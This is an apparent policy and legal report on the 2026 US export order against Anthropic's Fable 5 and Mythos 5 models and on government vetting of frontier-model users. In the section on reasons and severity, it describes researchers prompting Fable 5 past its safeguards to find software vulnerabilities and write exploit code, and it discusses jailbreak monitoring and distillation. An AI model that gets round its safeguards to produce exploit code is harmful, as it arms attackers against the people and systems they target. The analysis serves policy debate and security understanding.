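Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer on a temporary visa in Boston. A passport would not have settled every case either, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person. Many requests also came from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig notes that a business may build a model into a sales platform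 or coding tool that foreign employees use, and Anthropic may know only which business holds the account.

Anthropic also had almost no time to build a check, as Gizmodo reports that the government gave it less than ninety minutes to comply. The company risked prosecution if it let a foreigner use the models, whereas shutting out Americans would lose it revenue and goodwill but would not violate the order. That evening it switched off both models for everyone, which turned the access restriction into a blockage, but kept its other models available.

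Anthropic knew which organisations were using Mythos 5, but an American bank or power company may employ foreign engineers, and each of them needed a licence. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on such employees could keep out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### How access came back

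Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees too.

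The exemption for employees made the restriction workable because Anthropic no longer had to know each user's nationality, only whether the user worked for a listed organisation. Anthropic said the approved users were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved.

The second letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for several days nobody could use the version designed for the public, although some users had access to the one with fewer safeguards. This makes some sense because the government could vet a short list of organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had deployed Fable 5.

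Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks". DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write that the company had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

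Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99 per cent of cases. The figure covers only that method, so it does not show how well the classifier blocks other methods.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Lever | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Content filtering for Fable 5, access restriction for Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
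| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign persons and for exports to any country | Access restriction | On paper, existing users in the United States who were not foreign persons, and anyone covered by a licence |
| 12 June, that evening | Anthropic switches off both models | Blockage | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations | Access restriction for Mythos 5, continued blockage of Fable 5 | Listed organisations (Mythos 5) |
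| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after Commerce lifts the controls | Stricter content filtering for Fable 5, access restriction for Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and approved organisations (Mythos 5) |

Mythos 5 stayed restricted after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on adding more American and foreign partners, although the export order no longer required it to do so.

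### Reasons in the letter and in the press

Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave as its legal ground a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. The letter gave no evidence of that risk, and Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

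The best-known explanation, which comes from outside the letter, is that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Gizmodo reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials learned of the research from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

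Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. At a congressional hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a similar account from an official, who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible bypass.

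*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another reported reason: a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That report relied on one source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. If true, this reason would fit the letter better than the Amazon research does, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't readily explain a control on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was already closed to the public.

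Personal and political hostility may have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Rozenshtein also says the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the letter included no evidence.

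### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers' finding was minor. When it gave the same tasks to other models, three less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which is everyday work for defenders.

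Sacks described the same finding as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. More than 80 executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

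Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could match what Fable 5 produced in the Amazon report, but it does not show how much more the same technique, or an improved one, might have obtained from Fable 5. Behind its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, which the weaker models lack. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any of those abilities. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the department assessed such risks at this centre, so the centre's reported finding weakens the case for the order.

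Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government could use. Under an incremental-risk standard, it would restrict a model only if the model materially added to what an adversary could already do. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability would be enough. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk standard. According to its evidence, the order achieved little because anyone could use Opus 4.8 to find the same flaws throughout the shutdown.

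A government might still act early because it can't take back a capability once it has spread. On this view, the worry was that somebody would turn a narrow bypass into a universal one and expose the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic had conceded that universal jailbreaks were likely to appear eventually, but it expected to detect and stop them through monitoring, and it kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days for that purpose. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether monitoring could catch a serious bypass before attackers did much harm, and there is no published evidence from the episode that settles this.

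### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The order also raised the question of whether a foreigner's conversation with an AI model counts as an export, which no US court had decided. The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Model weights fit this framework best. Mayer Brown notes that the June order instead treated the model itself as the controlled item, apparently for the first time, and did not name the items for which the model would supply necessary information.

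The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner. They also include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the law calls a "deemed export" and treats as an export to that person's home country.

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the model runs on a server and she receives an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry has long read as meaning that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

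In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

If the programmer is a Canadian citizen working in Chicago on a temporary visa, nothing crosses a border, so the government must show that Anthropic has released technology to her. The regulation *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. The programmer sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls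 it a stretch to treat her access as a release. It adds that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government has a much stronger case that Anthropic releases technology to its foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best argument is that access can amount to a slow form of copying. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model can acquire some of the original's abilities without containing its weights. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models in this way. The government can argue that it makes little sense to protect only the weights if answers can transfer the valuable part of a model.

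Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with much effort, yet the definition of a deemed export covers source code and expressly excludes object code. The Review argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an AI model's answers a controlled release.

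This reply works better for the programmer in Chicago than for the one in Toronto, because the exclusion of object code applies to releases inside the United States. Sending a controlled program abroad can still be an export even if the program is only object code. For users abroad, the stronger reply is that Anthropic doesn't send them a program.

The distillation argument also doesn't justify the whole order, because someone who asks ten questions a day can't copy a frontier model. A limit on the number of requests, or a ban on customers who appear to be collecting training data, would address the risk more directly than a licence requirement for every foreigner.

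### The provisions that the letter cited

One of the letter's two main legal grounds lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence" use or user. The provision concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied the same licence requirement to citizens of every foreign country, including those outside that set, such as Norway.

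The government could argue that a Russian officer might pose as a Norwegian nurse or use her account. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide requirement imposed for this reason "without precedent".

The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An interim control lets the government act before writing a permanent rule. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the power before. The section may help the government show that it can control a frontier model as a technology. But according to Harvard Law Review, neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to the technology is an export.

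Four members of the House, two from each party, also asked whether the department had followed the required process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they cited a part of the same statute that calls for consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. That answer did not cover the separate process for emerging technologies, which the lawmakers had also asked about.

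Anthropic might have had a defence in an exception for published software, which reflects the free-speech principle that the government should not restrict information already open to the public. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible for Fable 5. However, the public could use Fable 5 but not download it, so Anthropic had published a service rather than the software. The exception also creates a difficulty for the government, because if giving someone access to Fable 5 releases its technology, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole public on 9 June. The defence is weaker for Mythos 5 because Anthropic never offered that model to the public.

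### Controlling the answers instead

The government could avoid the dispute over access by treating particular answers as the export. A user plainly receives an answer, and some answers may contain information necessary for developing a controlled weapon. Just Security gives the example of a foreign user who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system.

This theory fits the June order poorly, because Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not name any category of answer. It would better support a duty to filter certain answers, or to obtain a licence before giving them to foreigners. Rozenshtein argues that, under this theory, a ban on all foreign access could be justified only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters did not work well enough. The legal case would depend on the same disputed facts as the security case.

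Sanctions law is another possible basis for the order. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so it has a clearer precedent for controlling a service. But that statute bars controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis than the export rules. Mayer Brown suggests a published rule that sets technical thresholds for any developer's model, which might serve Commerce better. Such a rule would treat companies alike, but it would not settle the question of remote access.

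### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, employs developers in Canada who used Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also ask the court to block enforcement while the case continued.

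MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The complaint also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review how agencies make decisions. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the competitive position it lost during the shutdown. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also feared that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

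The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The court therefore did not rule on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

The threat of a similar order can still influence companies that have not received one. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next AI company to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

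## Who decides which users may have a restricted AI model?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves which users could have a restricted model. The US government then began to take part in those decisions. By that time, researchers had worked out how a company could give different users different levels of access, but they had written less about who should choose the users.

### Using a model without holding a copy

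*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them enough information to build a modified version. An early example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that only approved users could use. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

The developer needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, governs who may use the system and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can leave medical texts out of the training data, or it can vet applicants and turn away anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. The second set, modification and reproduction controls, stops users from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining a copy of the model.

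Shevlane argues against simply publishing part of a system, using an example from Microsoft. Researchers there released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either couldn't run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot. Anyone who receives the files can also pass them on, whereas a company that hosts its model can cut a user off.

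One criticism of structured access is that it centralises power in technology companies. Shevlane replies that it doesn't have to, because other organisations could take over decisions about access, or governments could regulate those decisions.

### Giving cyber defenders a head start

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied similar ideas to cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). The paper argues that developers look at how attackers could misuse a model but rarely check whether defenders could use it safely. Attackers may steal a model, develop their own or use an open-source one that is nearly as good, so refusing everyone can leave defenders worse off. The paper proposes three levels of "differential access", which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers do.

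| Level | Models it suits | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk | Everyone, or defenders whom the developer actively encourages | Early access and financial incentives for many companies that protect critical infrastructure |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Tools for writing exploits, for a large number of security researchers under monitoring |
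| Deny by Default | Highest-risk | A very small number of defenders | The model's owner uses it to test other organisations' defences for them |

A developer chooses a level by considering the model, the defenders and its own goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software. To rate the model, the institute borrows a scale from Britain's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no cyber skills) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). A model's rating is its highest score in any area, so one that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. Safeguards can lower a model's effective score and make the model suitable for the public.

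The developer assesses defenders by how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them. In the institute's sample tiers, makers of operating systems get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security companies and independent researchers can use it to write a program proving that a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against dual-use requests, which could help either attackers or defenders.

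These criteria can conflict. A rural hospital badly needs protection but has few security staff, so it would rank low on secure use. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests giving access to software suppliers and security companies whose work protects many such organisations at once. The hospital then depends on its supplier to act. Organisations with access also become more attractive targets, since an attacker who steals their login can use the model without having to steal it.

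The size of the group also matters. Suppose a new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in common software, and each partner can repair four a day. Twenty partners would need 37.5 days to fix them all, and 60 would need 12.5. Both cases add up to 750 partner-days of access, so a longer list doesn't have to mean a greater risk of leaks. This assumes that no two partners fix the same flaw and that the extra 40 partners are as careful as the first 20, which gives a company reason to vet them.

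### Glasswing, Daybreak and the two versions of Astra

Anthropic's Project Glasswing came close to the institute's stricter levels. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 a preview of the Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and that Anthropic later expanded the programme. OpenAI has a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, says that Glasswing began with a handful of partners and that both companies often gave their most powerful models to major business customers. A large customer may well be an important defender, but the company also has a commercial reason to include it.

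Partners in Glasswing are organisations, so Anthropic checks each partner's identity and relies on that partner to control which employees use the model. Anthropic can also revoke access quickly. On 12 June it cut off every Mythos 5 partner in one evening, although none had broken a rule.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in two versions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while approved users can get a less restricted one. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to offer the less restricted version through Daybreak. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the choice of partners therefore determines who can do advanced security work with the model.

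### The executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

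- ask the government whether a model is covered
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with officials to select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer, although news reports often described them as a delay before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that another early draft would have made the review mandatory. The signed order expressly doesn't authorise a licensing or approval requirement for new models.

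Lawyers and analysts disagreed about what "voluntary" would mean in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, expected that participation might be close to mandatory, because a company that refused would risk reputational damage and national security scrutiny. Events soon supported the second view for large American companies. OpenAI agreed to a restricted release within a month, two weeks after the government's order had led Anthropic to take two models offline. The warning about gaps still applies to developers whom Washington can't easily pressure.

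The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or provide an appeal for an organisation that officials reject. It also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court. An American company left off the list therefore has no obvious place to complain, much like an Iranian business whose mobile operator refuses it Internet Pro.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

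OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. The company said it had previewed the models for the government and, at the government's request, was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). AsiaOne reported that there were roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named, and that the Trump administration had approved them.

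Those two accounts differ because a company that shares its list with officials may still be making the choice, but not if it needs their approval. The practical difference depends on whether officials could remove a name from the list, which is unclear from both accounts.

OpenAI's risk rules did not clearly require such a small group of users. The company said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross its risk threshold. OpenAI favoured a phased release because people might combine Sol with other tools in ways the company had not foreseen, but it said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

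### Did the White House choose the recipients?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest frontier models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) took this to mean that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval.

A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, Income Magazine's Romanian account of the CNBC report, adds that the official called participation in government testing voluntary and said companies decide when and how widely to release a model. These statements mostly don't address who chooses the early users. The June order openly provides for officials to help select trusted partners, so a company could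 choose its own release date and still give early access to partners whom officials had helped choose.

Public descriptions of Gold Eagle, a new government programme, don't support a claim by one of CNBC's sources that it would put the White House in charge of deciding which organisations can test or use the most advanced models. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon to prevent duplicate scanning for flaws, confirm the flaws that organisations find and prioritise repairs. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* says the programme leaves the order's separate process for early access to models unchanged.

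Officials could still use Gold Eagle informally to identify organisations they trust. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the White House declined to name the companies taking part. The evidence that the government selects users is strongest for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI itself said the government had asked for a limited preview and knew who was in it. The broader claim about Glasswing and Daybreak comes from two anonymous sources.

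### A finished framework that stayed unpublished

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this did not describe the framework's contents. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

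By then, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the secret framework published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Large companies had read the rules, but open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reported that people outside the administration were confused about it.

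A developer that has read the framework can prepare for a review while still building a model, but a newcomer may not know what officials will ask for or how to get its customers onto the list. This gives established companies an advantage even if officials treat every application fairly.

There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. Attackers could learn something from the test questions, and a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the criteria for partners, since attackers would learn little from a rule that a partner must, for example, operate a power grid and have security staff on duty at all hours.

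The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, also treats the choice of partners and the assessment of models as separate problems. It objects that trusted partners have no established criteria to meet, and that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for partners based on the functions they perform, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments of models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

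These research centres don't depend on money from AI developers. But the ones the federation names already work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure. Published criteria would do more to limit favouritism, because a rejected organisation could compare itself with the ones that officials accepted.

### Since September

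The government then turned to how companies control their own models. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

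Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January. None of the milestones CNA lists covers how trusted partners are chosen. An auditor might find a company's model unsafe without asking why one hospital group had early access and another did not.

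### The dispute over discretion

Critics from both parties objected to the lack of rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, with no law, process or oversight. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called federal policy "increasingly draconian and opaque", according to The National. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had supported the administration's earlier light regulation, wrote that the restrictions on Anthropic significantly increased central control over advanced computing.

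Favouritism is also hard for outsiders to detect, because neither the list of partners nor the criteria for choosing them are public. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned when Trump signed the order that officials could use their role against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware replied that this was no longer hypothetical, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That example concerns a developer, though, and doesn't show that officials have rejected a user for political reasons.

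John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objects that people who develop or use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the right to receive information and to speak anonymously. A vetting process usually removes anonymity. However, the First Amendment mainly restrains the government, so Coleman's argument depends on who chooses the customers. If OpenAI picks 20 customers on its own, a rejected customer probably has no free-speech claim, but it might have one if officials pick them. Calling the process voluntary therefore gives the government a legal defence as well as a political one.

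The administration's security argument best supports a short head start. Gold reports that a senior White House official told reporters the new models could discover vulnerabilities on a scale "that we have not seen before". Defenders who get such a model first can repair flaws before attackers find them. This justifies choosing partners who can make many repairs quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping their names or the selection criteria secret. The argument also weakens as the preview gets longer, because other developers catch up. On the day of the CNBC report, Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it said came close to Fable and GPT-5.6. According to Income Magazine, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed its innovation.

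The companies have mostly asked for predictable rules. Combs reports that OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 preview as a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Gold reports widespread calls in the industry for more consistent regulation. A settled process would meet the companies' main concern even if it were kept secret from everyone else, so their interests only partly match those of the critics.

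### Would published tiers solve the problem?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a system in which regulators would publish the rules for access. Both work at the SAFE AI Foundation. They argue that developers' safety policies and existing laws set out what a developer must do as models improve, but rarely who may use the results. Their proposal has three tiers:

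- Tier 1, for learning, covers deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download.
- Tier 2, for research and development, requires users to register and identify themselves, with stricter conditions for more capable models.
- Tier 3, for frontier systems, admits only vetted organisations for approved purposes. The operator logs their use and can revoke access.

Four measures determine a system's tier: its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). Each measure points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one counts:

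*T* = max{*T*(*C*), *T*(*A*), *T*(*D*), *T*(*S*)}

For example, a homework tutor built on a frontier model might score 3 for capability and 1 on everything else. It belongs in Tier 3, because its harmless purpose doesn't offset the model's dangerous capability.

Under this rule, a regulator that judged Fable 5 and the public version of Astra by their underlying capability would close them to the public, however good their filters were, because both are frontier systems. A regulator could avoid this by testing the filtered service instead of the model behind it, but Toh and Jain don't say which it should test. *Asymmetry by Design* handles this case better because it allows for safeguards lowering a model's effective capability.

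Toh and Jain's proposal answers part of the complaint about secrecy. They want an independent evaluation body to certify tiers, and an international standards body to publish the criteria, the evidence each tier requires and the conditions of access. Companies would get the repeatable process they want, and a small developer could read the same rules as OpenAI.

It does much less to prevent favouritism, because the four measures classify AI systems, not the people who apply to use them. For Tier 3, Toh and Jain say access should depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. They don't explain how to compare two applicants or what a rejected applicant can do.

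Toh and Jain's mathematics also leaves open which users get access. A regulator sets the greatest risk it will tolerate and then allows the broadest access that stays within it. Suppose it will accept one serious misuse a year, and one vetted user in 10,000 would misuse the model in that time. It can admit 10,000 users. If better vetting cuts the rate to one in 100,000, it can admit 100,000. But the calculation gives only the number of users, so officials could fill those places with water utilities or with their political allies. In practice nobody knows the misuse rate, and Toh and Jain describe their curves as illustrative rather than measured.

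They compare the international body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the Internet. The task force doesn't decide who may use a protocol, so it has never had to refuse an applicant. A body that controls access to frontier models would need the power to refuse applicants, and protection from governments and companies that want to influence it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to set criteria for partners, which would do more to settle who gets access because they would apply to the organisations seeking it.

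The free-speech objection would remain, and would be stronger for some users. People could use Tier 1 models anonymously, but higher Tier 2 systems might require identity checks and monitoring, and Tier 3 would require full identification and logging. A journalist who wanted to use a frontier model to examine leaked government files would have to convince a regulator that her organisation had a legitimate need, and the operator would keep a record of what she asked.

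## How are countries and companies sorted into levels of access?

Officials can discuss 20 trusted partners one by one, but not every customer of a chip maker or cloud company. Governments therefore often restrict access by country, so that every buyer in Norway gets one level of access and every buyer in Iran another. Because a company can easily open an office abroad, its access under these rules usually also depends on where its headquarters are or who owns it.

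Governments and AI companies can restrict access by country at four points. A government can require a licence to ship AI chips to certain countries, or to let companies from those countries rent computing power on chips located elsewhere. It can also control where an AI company sends its model weights. The AI company can refuse accounts to customers from certain countries, whether or not a government orders it to. Restrictions on chips and rented computing power mainly determine who can train and run their own models, while restrictions on weights and accounts determine who can use models made by others.

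### Three groups of countries

In January 2025, the Biden administration in its last days tried to sort all countries by their access to advanced AI chips. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for these chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement for some countries.

The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The rule divided countries into three groups:

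- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could obtain chips almost freely.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could obtain almost none. The Chinese territory of Macau was in the same group.
- Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data centre operators could go beyond it.

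Customers in the middle group could place small orders without a licence. The limit for each customer was 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The rule also controlled model weights, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and American partners had protested. Poland and Switzerland, for example, were in the middle group with countries that had much weaker ties to Washington.

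The announcement left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still mattered. In May, BIS (2026) published guidance confirming that one requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

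BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the rescission also removed the export classification for model weights. The government therefore dropped its only general control on weights five months after it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a letter to one company.

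### The rule on rented computing power

Under the 2023 test, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips without a licence, but it could apparently rent time on them in another country. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand for rented chips. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

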